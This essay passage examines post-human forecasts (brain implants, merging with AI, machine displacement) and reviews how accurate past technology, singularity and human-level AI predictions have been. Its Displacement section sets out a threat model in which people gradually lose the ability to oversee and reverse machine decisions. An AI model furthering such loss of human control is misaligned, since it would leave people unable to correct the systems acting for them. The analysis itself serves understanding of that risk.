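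More electrodes may not be enough. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act at only about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. If they are right, the person is the slow part of the system. Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises more than 200 bits a second on the company's own benchmark, but that is a claim about the device's capacity and doesn't show that anyone can think of things to say at that rate.

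Kurzweil could answer that his robots would bypass this bottleneck by extending the thinking parts of the brain directly instead of reading intended movements. Evidence from cursor control would then do little to weaken or support his forecast, and there isn't much other evidence for it. Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes, or one for roughly every 340 million neurons in the brain. As for sending information into the brain, Xing and colleagues describe five people who received electrical stimulation of the cortex for between two and ten years. The stimulation gave them sensations of touch, but nobody has yet sent a person a thought.

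Grinin and Grinin are sceptical about replacing the body with machinery, partly for engineering reasons. The immune system attacks foreign objects, implanting a device injures tissue, and some carbon nanotubes that once looked promising turned out to be toxic. Clinical experience is more encouraging, but limited. In the BrainGate trials, 14 people lived with implants for a combined total of about 33 years, and researchers recorded 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were irritation and similar problems where the connector passes through the skin.

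Two problems a year may be acceptable to someone who can't otherwise speak, but a healthy office worker who already has a mouse would have little reason to accept them. Some users also come to depend on their implants. One woman in the Netherlands relied on hers for more than three years as her only way to start a conversation. She had to give it up when she could no longer control it reliably, although engineers found no fault in the device.

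Musk says implants will eventually go beyond repair and augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically" (*Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*, IBTimes UK). People in Silicon Valley call the expected union of human and artificial intelligence the Merge, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a profile of Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh. Arbaugh likes the idea of being a cyborg, and he uses his implant to browse the web, send messages and play games. The first implant any regulator has approved for sale is more modest still. It has eight contacts that rest outside the brain's tough outer membrane, and it helps people with spinal injuries open and close a hand (Kovalev, 2026, *Brain-computer interfaces in China*).

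If Kurzweil is right that a link to the cloud will increase a person's intelligence a millionfold, almost all of that person's thinking would take place in the cloud. It might still be the person's own if the biological part set the aims and the rest worked toward them. Otherwise, the merger would be hard to distinguish from replacement by machines.

### Displacement

People could stop being the leading agents without any change to their bodies. For that to happen, machines would have to make most of the important decisions, people would have to be unable to take back control of those decisions, and the machines' choices would have to stop depending on what people want. Autonomous technology by itself would only begin to meet these conditions, because people can delegate decisions and still be able to take back control. An airline passenger, for example, leaves every decision about the flight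 to others but is free to take the train next time.

People can withdraw this kind of delegation only if they notice when a system is deciding badly, have another way to do the job, and can switch to it in time and without too much expense or harm. A household with a faulty thermostat meets all these conditions. A stock exchange whose programs trade thousands of times a second may not be able to switch in time, and a hospital that has dismissed the staff who knew the old procedures may have no other way to do the work. People can therefore lose control gradually, even if no machine rebels and no one decides to give up control.

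*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies have had to pay some attention to ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all this work, that pressure would weaken. Any one company could still put people back in charge, but it would probably lose business to rivals that didn't, so companies as a whole might be unable to reverse the change. This seems to me the most plausible way for people to lose control. It still requires that governments fail to act while voters can make them, and technology alone doesn't determine whether that happens.

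Keeping a human formally in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied the operators of automated industrial plants. Designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves operators to do the tasks that designers couldn't automate and to watch for failures. People are bad at watching for rare events. They also lose skills they don't practise, so operators have to take over in the most difficult conditions with little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

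Air France Flight 447 is a well-known example. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had the authority to fly the plane, and it could still fly, but they put it into a stall and did not recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Grinin and Grinin say that one of the main features of the Cybernetic Revolution is control over human activity to remove the harmful influence of the "human factor". Bainbridge's work suggests that automation often shifts this influence to the system's designers and to rare emergencies, when people must step in. That counts against the idea that self-regulating systems make people unnecessary. The danger is that people could remain responsible for such systems long after losing the ability to correct them. Calling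 that situation post-human would be misleading, since it depends so heavily on humans. Regular practice and simulators can preserve the necessary skills if someone funds them.

### One label for several futures

These changes could happen separately. People could live to 150 and still keep tight control of their machines, or they could lose all control of them without any change to their bodies or lifespans. Progress in treating sickle-cell disease is therefore no evidence that machines will displace anyone.

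If altered biology, merger and displacement each had a hypothetical 20 per cent chance of happening this century, independently of the others, there would be a 49 per cent chance of at least one and a less than 1 per cent chance of all three. In reality the three probably aren't independent, because superhuman AI would make each of them more likely. But a forecaster who predicts a "post-human era" without saying which of the three they mean can claim to be right if only the easiest happens, while readers picture the most dramatic.

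Some of the best-known objections are about whether a post-human future would be good. Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature and that biotechnology could damage both, so he wants governments to regulate it. His worry assumes that the technology is likely to work, so it can't be evidence against that. Grinin and Grinin agree that prudence is needed, and mention the surplus of boys in China after parents could learn a baby's sex before birth. Fukuyama's objection does make a post-human future less likely when legislators accept it. Many countries already forbid heritable gene editing, which makes designed children less likely than the science alone would suggest.

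Other critics say that these forecasts are religious hopes in technical language. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argues that popular writing on robotics and AI follows the same pattern as Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world: a corrupt present, an imminent transformation, and perfected bodies in a world without death. The resemblance is easy to see in Kurzweil, who expects medicine to start outpacing ageing while he is in his eighties and looks forward to digital copies of particular people, with their memories and personalities.

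The natural reply is in the spirit of Chalmers, who laid out the case for an intelligence explosion premise by premise. A critic who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise or a faulty step, and pointing to the hopes of the person making the argument does neither. I think this reply succeeds against dismissing the whole subject as a substitute religion. It is less effective where a forecast rests mainly on the forecaster's judgement, because hope can easily influence judgement. Someone with no interest in living for ever can examine Chalmers's premises, but accepting Kurzweil's date for when robots in the capillaries will connect the brain to the cloud depends much more on trusting him.

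## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

When a forecast rests largely on judgement, it helps to know how often similar forecasts have come true. Several researchers have checked old collections of technology forecasts, and for those made more than ten years ahead they report success rates from 3 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

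### The main collections

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 per cent passed, with an average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives.

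The pass mark was quite strict. If seven judges chose "Okay" and one chose "Not yet", the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed.

Even so, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They also published a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply chances of 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have put each of the main hundred above 83 per cent. This counts against a gentler reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which they thought only that each innovation had a good chance. For comparison, untrained people answering fairly hard general-knowledge questions are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they say they are 90 per cent sure.

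Military forecasters seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) examined 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A forecast counted as entirely true if any country had the system in use, on sale or fully tested by 2020. The average score was 0.76.

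Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked whether forecasters got the date right. They allowed an error of 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted event, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Nearly 40 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years were accurate within this margin, compared with only 14 per cent of longer ones. The longer group did not include forecasts of more than 20 years, which Fye and colleagues had removed as outliers. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 report for the US defence department with similar findings. The report's author, Carie Mullins, also worked on the 2013 paper, so the report is not independent confirmation.

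Holden Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions by the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were not professional forecasters, and Karnofsky writes on his blog Cold Takes that he wanted people whom nobody had picked for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and gave each prediction 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. Over horizons of at least 30 years, Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, concluded that the three "weren’t great, but weren’t terrible either".

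An older study found a similar figure for predictions made before electronic computers. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) reported that less than half of the American predictions it collected had come true or were on the way to doing so.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, listed in 1967 | up to 33 years | average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
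| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20–30 years | a working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | dated technology forecasts | over 10 years | event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Leech | three writers' non-fiction | 30 years or more | clearly right | about 35–50% |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | varied | fulfilled or in progress | under 50% |

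### Why the scores are hard to compare

Heinlein wrote in 1949, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." The first satellite went up eight years later, and the first person reached orbit four years after that. Under Kott and Perconti's lenient rule, which requires only an experimental system in use, the forecast would count as entirely true.

Arb gave Heinlein's remark about space travel no points. The remark comes from a scene in which a couple discuss an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon because of her weak heart. Arb's scorer therefore took "space travel" to mean travel for ordinary people, which did not exist in 1999. This strict reading fits the scene better, but a reader who saw only the sentence would probably choose the lenient one. Opinions of Heinlein's whole record also vary widely. In 1997 a critic named Rye called his predictions for the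 year 2000 laughably inaccurate, while *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions* describes them as bold and, on the whole, accurate.

Scoring rules for dates can also give conflicting results. Suppose someone in 1990 predicted an invention for 2020. If it arrived in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the invention existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they would accept only 2011 to 2029. If it arrived in 2026, the verdicts would be reversed. Neither rule is always stricter, so it is risky to compare 76 per cent with 14 per cent and conclude that military forecasters are more accurate.

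Many forecasts are also conditional. Kott and Perconti turned statements such as "if research goes well, this technology could be available by 2020" into plain predictions that it would be. One of their sources, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, had discussed his uncertainty at length, but they did not account for it in their scores. The programmer Dan Luu, who scored well-known futurists, left out statements that something "may" happen, because they are true whether it happens or not. His approach is safer, but it makes a forecaster who hedges the doubtful predictions and states only the easy ones firmly look better than one who states them all firmly.

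Partial credit makes a further difference. Using the same 81 military forecasts, we can get four success rates:

- 73 per cent scored above 0.5.
- The average score was 76 per cent.
- 81 per cent scored at least 0.5.
- 89 per cent pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active.

The last figure measures something much weaker than accuracy, because researchers can work on a promising idea for decades without making it work. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that grades its own predictions, graded one of them more generously. It predicted an investigation into a media company over the misuse of generative AI in the 2024 American election, and marked the prediction "Partial" with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time."

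People also tend to remember the successes. In 1964 Asimov described life in 2014, including telephones with screens for reading documents and looking at photographs. When 2014 came, newspapers praised his forecasts as highly accurate. By Arb's count, which included the forecasts that nobody quotes, about half were right. Choosing authors by fame reduces this bias but may not remove it, since writers whose forecasts soon looked silly were perhaps less likely to stay famous.

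Judges who know what happened can read it into almost any vague forecast. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted an accounting system that would treat wealth as energy. Some admirers now say he foresaw Bitcoin, because producing bitcoins uses electricity, but Luu points out that Bitcoin has almost none of the properties Fuller described. Kott and Perconti's judges faced a milder version of this problem, because they had to interpret forecasts written two or three decades earlier.

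Luu's scores show how much accuracy figures depend on who does the scoring. An article credited Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy and cited a list of his predictions, but Luu checked the list and scored it at 7 per cent. Although Luu is a severe judge, that gap is too large to come from a few borderline cases. He also gave 3 per cent to the part he had read of a 1997 book by the physicist Michio Kaku, and 10 per cent to the business futurist Patrick Dixon.

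In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried using language models to automate such scoring. On one of Asimov's newspaper articles, ten of the predictions the model identified matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the method works. Automation could make it practical to score many more forecasters, but someone would still have to decide how to interpret ambiguous terms such as "space travel".

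Success rates also depend on how difficult the predictions were. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were negative, such as that nobody would travel in time. Some of the military forecasts were negative as well, and a few contradicted others on the list. One was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another was that no such guns would be available on the ground or in the air, so at most one could be right. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most old forecasts have no baseline for comparison. If experts in 1967 had estimated the probability of each item on Kahn and Wiener's list, we could tell whether a 45 per cent success rate was good.

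Kott and Perconti cite a study of predictions made in 1981, when researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72 per cent) proved right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence of skill.

More seriously, all these studies ignore developments that forecasters failed to predict, because they score only the predictions forecasters made. A general who named ten future weapons and got nine right would score 90 per cent, even if the list omitted the weapon that decided the next war. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that such omissions matter as much as false alarms, and suggest that future researchers measure them.

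### What the studies agree on

The clearest pattern is that forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than others. Albright found that about 80 per cent of forecasts about computing and communications were right, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, communications, command and electronic warfare had an average accuracy score of 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about direct-fire weapons scored 0.50. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computers and robots, but their data did not explain it.

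Albright thinks the reason is that computing already had a steady trend in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment, and their experiments produced improvements that kept the trend going. Forecasters could therefore assume that computers would become much cheaper and ask what people would do with them. This is plausible, but the three studies cover overlapping decades in which one exceptional trend continued, so they provide less evidence that trends in general are safe to extend.

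Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) illustrates the risk of forecasting from current trends. He based his argument on fast growth in population, economic output and the speed of travel. All three trends seemed as well established as the progress of computing, but they soon slowed. Toffler had to choose among trends without knowing, as we do now, which would last.

Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. An expert's judgement that an invention will come therefore deserves more trust than the expert's date for it.

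Expertise may help less than one would expect. Wise found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular field made no difference. Luu concluded nearly the opposite, because the accurate forecasters he studied knew their subjects deeply, while the inaccurate ones applied a single big idea to everything. But he admits that he chose the accurate group from memory, so he may have overlooked equally knowledgeable people who were wrong. Wise's sample is better evidence on this question, though it ends in 1940.

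Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. They could measure timing errors only for events that eventually happened, which may be why their finding seems to clash with the common complaint that futurists are always too optimistic. Kahn and Wiener's list contains many things that never happened. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist Kay (1998) noted that we still don't mine the oceans or live in colonies under the sea. He argued that anyone who had projected the trends of 1966 would have expected too much in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and too little only in electronics.

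Some of these ideas failed for reasons that had little to do with engineering. Kay wrote that automated grocery shops were technically feasible by 1998, but people didn't want them. American and Soviet engineers dug craters with nuclear explosives, and the fallout was one good reason to stop. Predicting a technology is therefore easier than predicting its use. Wise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technology itself. This is a reason to doubt forecasts of a post-human era, which are mostly claims about effects.

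Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein (2015), in *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies*, found that frequent revision made forecasts of health technology more accurate. But forecasters can also change a date without improving how they arrive at it. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by 2011 medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years after only 15 had passed, and Luu found no sign that he had changed his method.

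### Can anyone see that far ahead?

Some critics think better methods would not help much. Fisher and Severini distinguish "weak" sceptics such as Modis, who make their own long-range forecasts with different curves, from "strong" ones, who think such forecasts are meaningless or at least deserve much less attention than shorter ones. Their main example of a strong sceptic is the philosopher Margaret Boden. In the last chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction*, she argued that believers in the singularity misunderstood how many obstacles lay ahead, and she described herself as sceptical of this kind of long-term thinking altogether. Similarly, the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

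If a forecast depends on ten advances, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, the chance that all ten will is only about 11 per cent. A forecaster can reply that engineers often find another route when one is blocked, which makes the true chance higher. But nobody can list the obstacles or the alternative routes decades in advance, so neither forecasters nor their critics can calculate the true chance reliably.

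The philosopher Karl Popper raised a more basic objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the course of history depends partly on the growth of knowledge, and that we can't use scientific methods to predict what we will only know later. Anyone who could describe next century's discovery in full would already have made it. The historian Mack argues in *Is specific technological progress predictable?* that technology isn't predictable if it responds to what societies want instead of following a fixed path. Societies can put the same technology to different uses, and people may need time to work out what an invention is for.

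The physicist Gerard O'Neill answered objections like Popper's by arguing that one could safely have predicted the car without foreseeing the petrol engine, because a steam engine would also have worked. Forecasters can sometimes predict what a technology will do without knowing how it will work. However, O'Neill also predicted many space colonies by about 2010. He may well have been right that several mechanisms could make them possible, but that did not give anyone a sufficient reason to build them.

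Some long-range technology forecasts have been accurate. Kahn and Wiener foresaw business computers and satellite television more than thirty years ahead, and the military forecasters of the 1990s did very well on sensors. The claim that nobody can forecast technology over decades is therefore false if taken literally, but sceptics have a much stronger case against forecasts that have no steady trend behind them or that depend on how whole societies will respond. Fisher and Severini take a similar position on AI. They don't rule out a transformation, but they think anyone who predicts one needs a strong argument, and that technical expertise alone isn't enough to supply it. They also blame universities for neglecting the very long run, which left the people forecasting it to develop their own methods with little outside criticism.

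Forecasters usually reply that people have to make decisions anyway. Kott and Perconti note that a major weapons programme commonly takes about twenty years from concept to first use, and that the underlying science often takes another ten. An army that chooses its research projects today is therefore already making assumptions about the 2050s. Planners who make no forecast usually assume that things will stay much as they are, but Wise found that predictions of no change were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change.

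Some forecasters say that accuracy is the wrong test. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes accuracy as desirable but not strictly necessary for success. John Vanston, who chaired a forecasting consultancy, wrote that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions, and that the best ones often fail because someone acts to prevent the outcome. This can happen, but anyone whose forecast failed could claim it did, so a forecaster who makes this claim should be able to show who acted and what they changed.

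Needing an estimate doesn't make it accurate, and Kott and Perconti themselves warn that a misleading forecast is worse than none. Because the historical evidence was poor, Muehlhauser's employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, planned to keep making numerical long-range forecasts that it could eventually check. This is slow, but it should produce better evidence than rereading old books. Many decisions don't require a precise date. A planner who can't tell whether a technology will arrive in 2035 or 2060 can still ask which investments would be worth making in both cases.

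## How have dated forecasts of the singularity and human-level AI fared?

None of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI or a singularity had come true by the end of 2026. Several of the forecast dates have passed, and others, including Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045, are still ahead. The table includes forecasts by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, who were among the founders of AI research; Hans Moravec, a roboticist; and J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology and AI.

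| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950) | A machine will fool an average questioner about 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation | about 2000 | Failed |
| Simon (1965) | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years" | 1985 | Failed |
| Good (1966) | It is "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | Failed |
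| Minsky (1970, disputed) | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence "in from three to eight years" | 1973–1978 | Failed, if he said it |
| Solomonoff (1985) | Computing speed will become infinite about four years after machines start to improve themselves | no calendar date | Untestable so far |
| Moravec (1988) | Robots with human intelligence will be "common within fifty years" | 2038 | Undecided |
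| Vinge (1993) | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | 2005–2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil (1999) | A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil (2005) | The Singularity, "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | 2045 | Undecided, and partly untestable |
| Hall (2011) | AI will be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade | 2021 | Failed |

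### Failed, undecided and untestable

Simon's forecast failed most clearly, because he named a period and allowed no exceptions. Good was more careful, calling his forecast only "more probable than not". If he meant a 55 per cent chance, he also allowed a 45 per cent chance that it would fail, so this one miss is weak evidence about his judgement.

The Minsky quotation comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine by the journalist Brad Darrach. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the quotation is poor evidence of what he believed, but it does show what a popular magazine was publishing at the time.

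Vinge made two dated forecasts in his 1993 essay. The first was that people would have "the technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. It is hard to say whether that forecast failed, because someone could argue that the means existed before anyone managed to use them. The second, that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, is easier to check. As he expected, it did not arrive before 2005, but he did not say how surprised he would be if it had not arrived by 2030.

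One intermediate step in Moravec's forecast has already come true. He estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations a second, and that this much computing would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2003 with 1,100 Apple desktop computers that cost about $5 million, and by 2017 a graphics card for about $700 could do the same. The price fell sooner than Moravec predicted, but robots with human intelligence did not arrive with the hardware. He may still be right about 2038, but the hardware alone isn't much evidence that he will be.

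Solomonoff's four years begin only when machines take over improving computers, so no calendar date can refute him yet. Other forecasts are untestable because nobody knows what would fulfil them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who predicted an "Omega point" in 2040. Readers have to study his paper closely to find out what that would be. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has a similar problem, because there is no unit for measuring the millionfold gain in intelligence he expects by then. His forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy in 2045 is testable, though.

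### Kurzweil and the Turing test

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is unusually precise because he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on it in 2002. They put up $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people.

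The test in Kurzweil's bet is much harder than Turing's five-minute conversation. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests in which judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, while Kurzweil's bet remains open.

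Kurzweil also predicts that in 2029 AI will do any job better and faster than people, according to RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency. Passing the test would not confirm that prediction, because a machine could pass by holding a good conversation and still be unable to do other jobs, such as repairing a boiler.

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) imagines a computer that fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He writes that Kapor would win their bet, but that his own view of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics say he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is reasonable for a forecast made thirty years ahead. Fye and colleagues, who allow an error of 30 per cent of the forecast horizon, would count any date from 2020 to 2038 as correct.

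### His score of 86 per cent

Kurzweil's claim to 86 per cent accuracy comes from the same essay. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. He had earlier given himself 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* found his predictions hard to score because their wording was vague.

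Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, organised independent assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false, making 531 assessments. A separate group rated the predictions on Youtopia, a volunteering site, with less careful controls. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

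| Assessor | Year predicted | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | (none) | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Lateness doesn't explain the difference for 2009. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" predictions, which he expected to come true within a year or two, added only 8 percentage points to the score he gave himself. Armstrong also allowed the predictions until the end of 2011 to come true. A few doubtful cases don't explain the difference either, because counting every "undecided" and "weakly false" rating from the nine volunteers as a success raises their score for Kurzweil only to about 68 per cent.

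The difference comes mostly from interpretation. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten predictions himself, and a reader who thought him too generous graded the same ten. The table shows both sets of grades for three of these predictions alongside Kurzweil's own.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | Weakly true | False |
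| People create most text by speaking to a computer | Partially correct | False | False |
| Spoken-language interfaces are everywhere, often with animated characters | Partially correct | Weakly true | False |

Kurzweil points out that he wrote that cables "are disappearing", not that they had gone. Armstrong looked at the cables around his own desk but gave some credit for the spread of wireless devices. The reader thought the world had more wired components than in 1999. Kurzweil admits that dictation does not produce most text, but gives himself partial credit because phones had just begun to offer it.

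Kurzweil is similarly generous in grading his other predictions. As evidence that computers are commonly embedded in clothing, he cites a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. To reach a dozen computers on or around each person, he counts each core of a multi-core processor as a computer. Luu found similar generosity in the forecasts themselves. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the true figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

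A forecast's error can be hard to judge even when everyone agrees on the facts, because it can be measured in years or in quantity. Kurzweil predicted that a leading supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. IBM's Sequoia reached roughly that speed in 2012, so he was about three years late. But the fastest machine at the end of 2009 managed less than two quadrillion, so his figure for that year was too high by a factor of about eleven. On a steep exponential curve, a small error in the date produces a large error in the amount, so critics and admirers can each cite the measure that supports their view.

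The volunteers' scores have weaknesses too. Most volunteers came from an online forum with a strong interest in AI, and they did not score anyone else's forecasts for comparison. Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise or lower the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long journeys and that local roads would still be ordinary ones. One volunteer marked these as two predictions, the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks because local roads had stayed the same.

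The volunteers were unanimous on only five of the statements for 2019, and marked all five false. These were mostly about virtual reality, such as a forecast of three-dimensional phone calls that could make people believe the other person was in the room. The volunteers gave the highest marks to a forecast that a human underclass would still exist, followed by one about encryption and the continuing loss of privacy. They disagreed most about the forecast that computers would be so common that a student's lack of one would rarely be a problem. Two failed forecasts, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic. Kurzweil was right that the technology would make this possible, but he did not foresee what would lead people to use it.

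Some readers suspected that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had largely come true by 2019. His predictions for 2029 might then come true in 2039 if he is always about ten years early, or in 2059 if change takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999. But he did better on software than on hardware or biology, and several of his forecasts about speech recognition and translation came true shortly before 2019. The abilities of current AI systems are therefore better evidence about his 2029 predictions than any correction based on his average delay.

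### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala examined a larger set of forecasts, drawn from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those dates to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But many forecasters chose a date 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 whom Armstrong and Sotala called experts and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else and probably made the same mistakes as their predecessors. They had theoretical reasons to expect this, because people develop good judgement through repetition and quick feedback, and predicting the invention of human-level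 AI provides neither.

The comparison with experts was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how a forecast was made, including whether it relied on "expert authority", rather than who made it. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures that group the forecasters by occupation. In this table, AGI researchers are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

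| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. After the correction, AGI researchers and futurists still tend to predict dates about twenty years ahead, but this tendency is much weaker among other AI researchers. People who expect human-level AI soon are presumably more likely to make a career of building it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led to their expertise rather than resulted from it.

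People who publicly volunteer a date may also be unusual. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that forecasts were probably too optimistic by decades, especially when people volunteered them instead of answering a survey. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and his results support this. His survey covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public forecasts before 1980, and most respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

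It can be rational to keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 gave it an even chance of arriving within twenty years, learned nothing useful afterwards, and kept giving the same answer. The chance that it would still not have arrived by 2026 would be about 10 per cent. That is low enough to count against the forecaster, but it doesn't prove that the method was foolish.

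Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau claim, which is that people predict welcome technologies will arrive at the latest date they could still live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and noticed that each expected it to happen around their own seventieth birthday. Kelly later generalized this into a "law" and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

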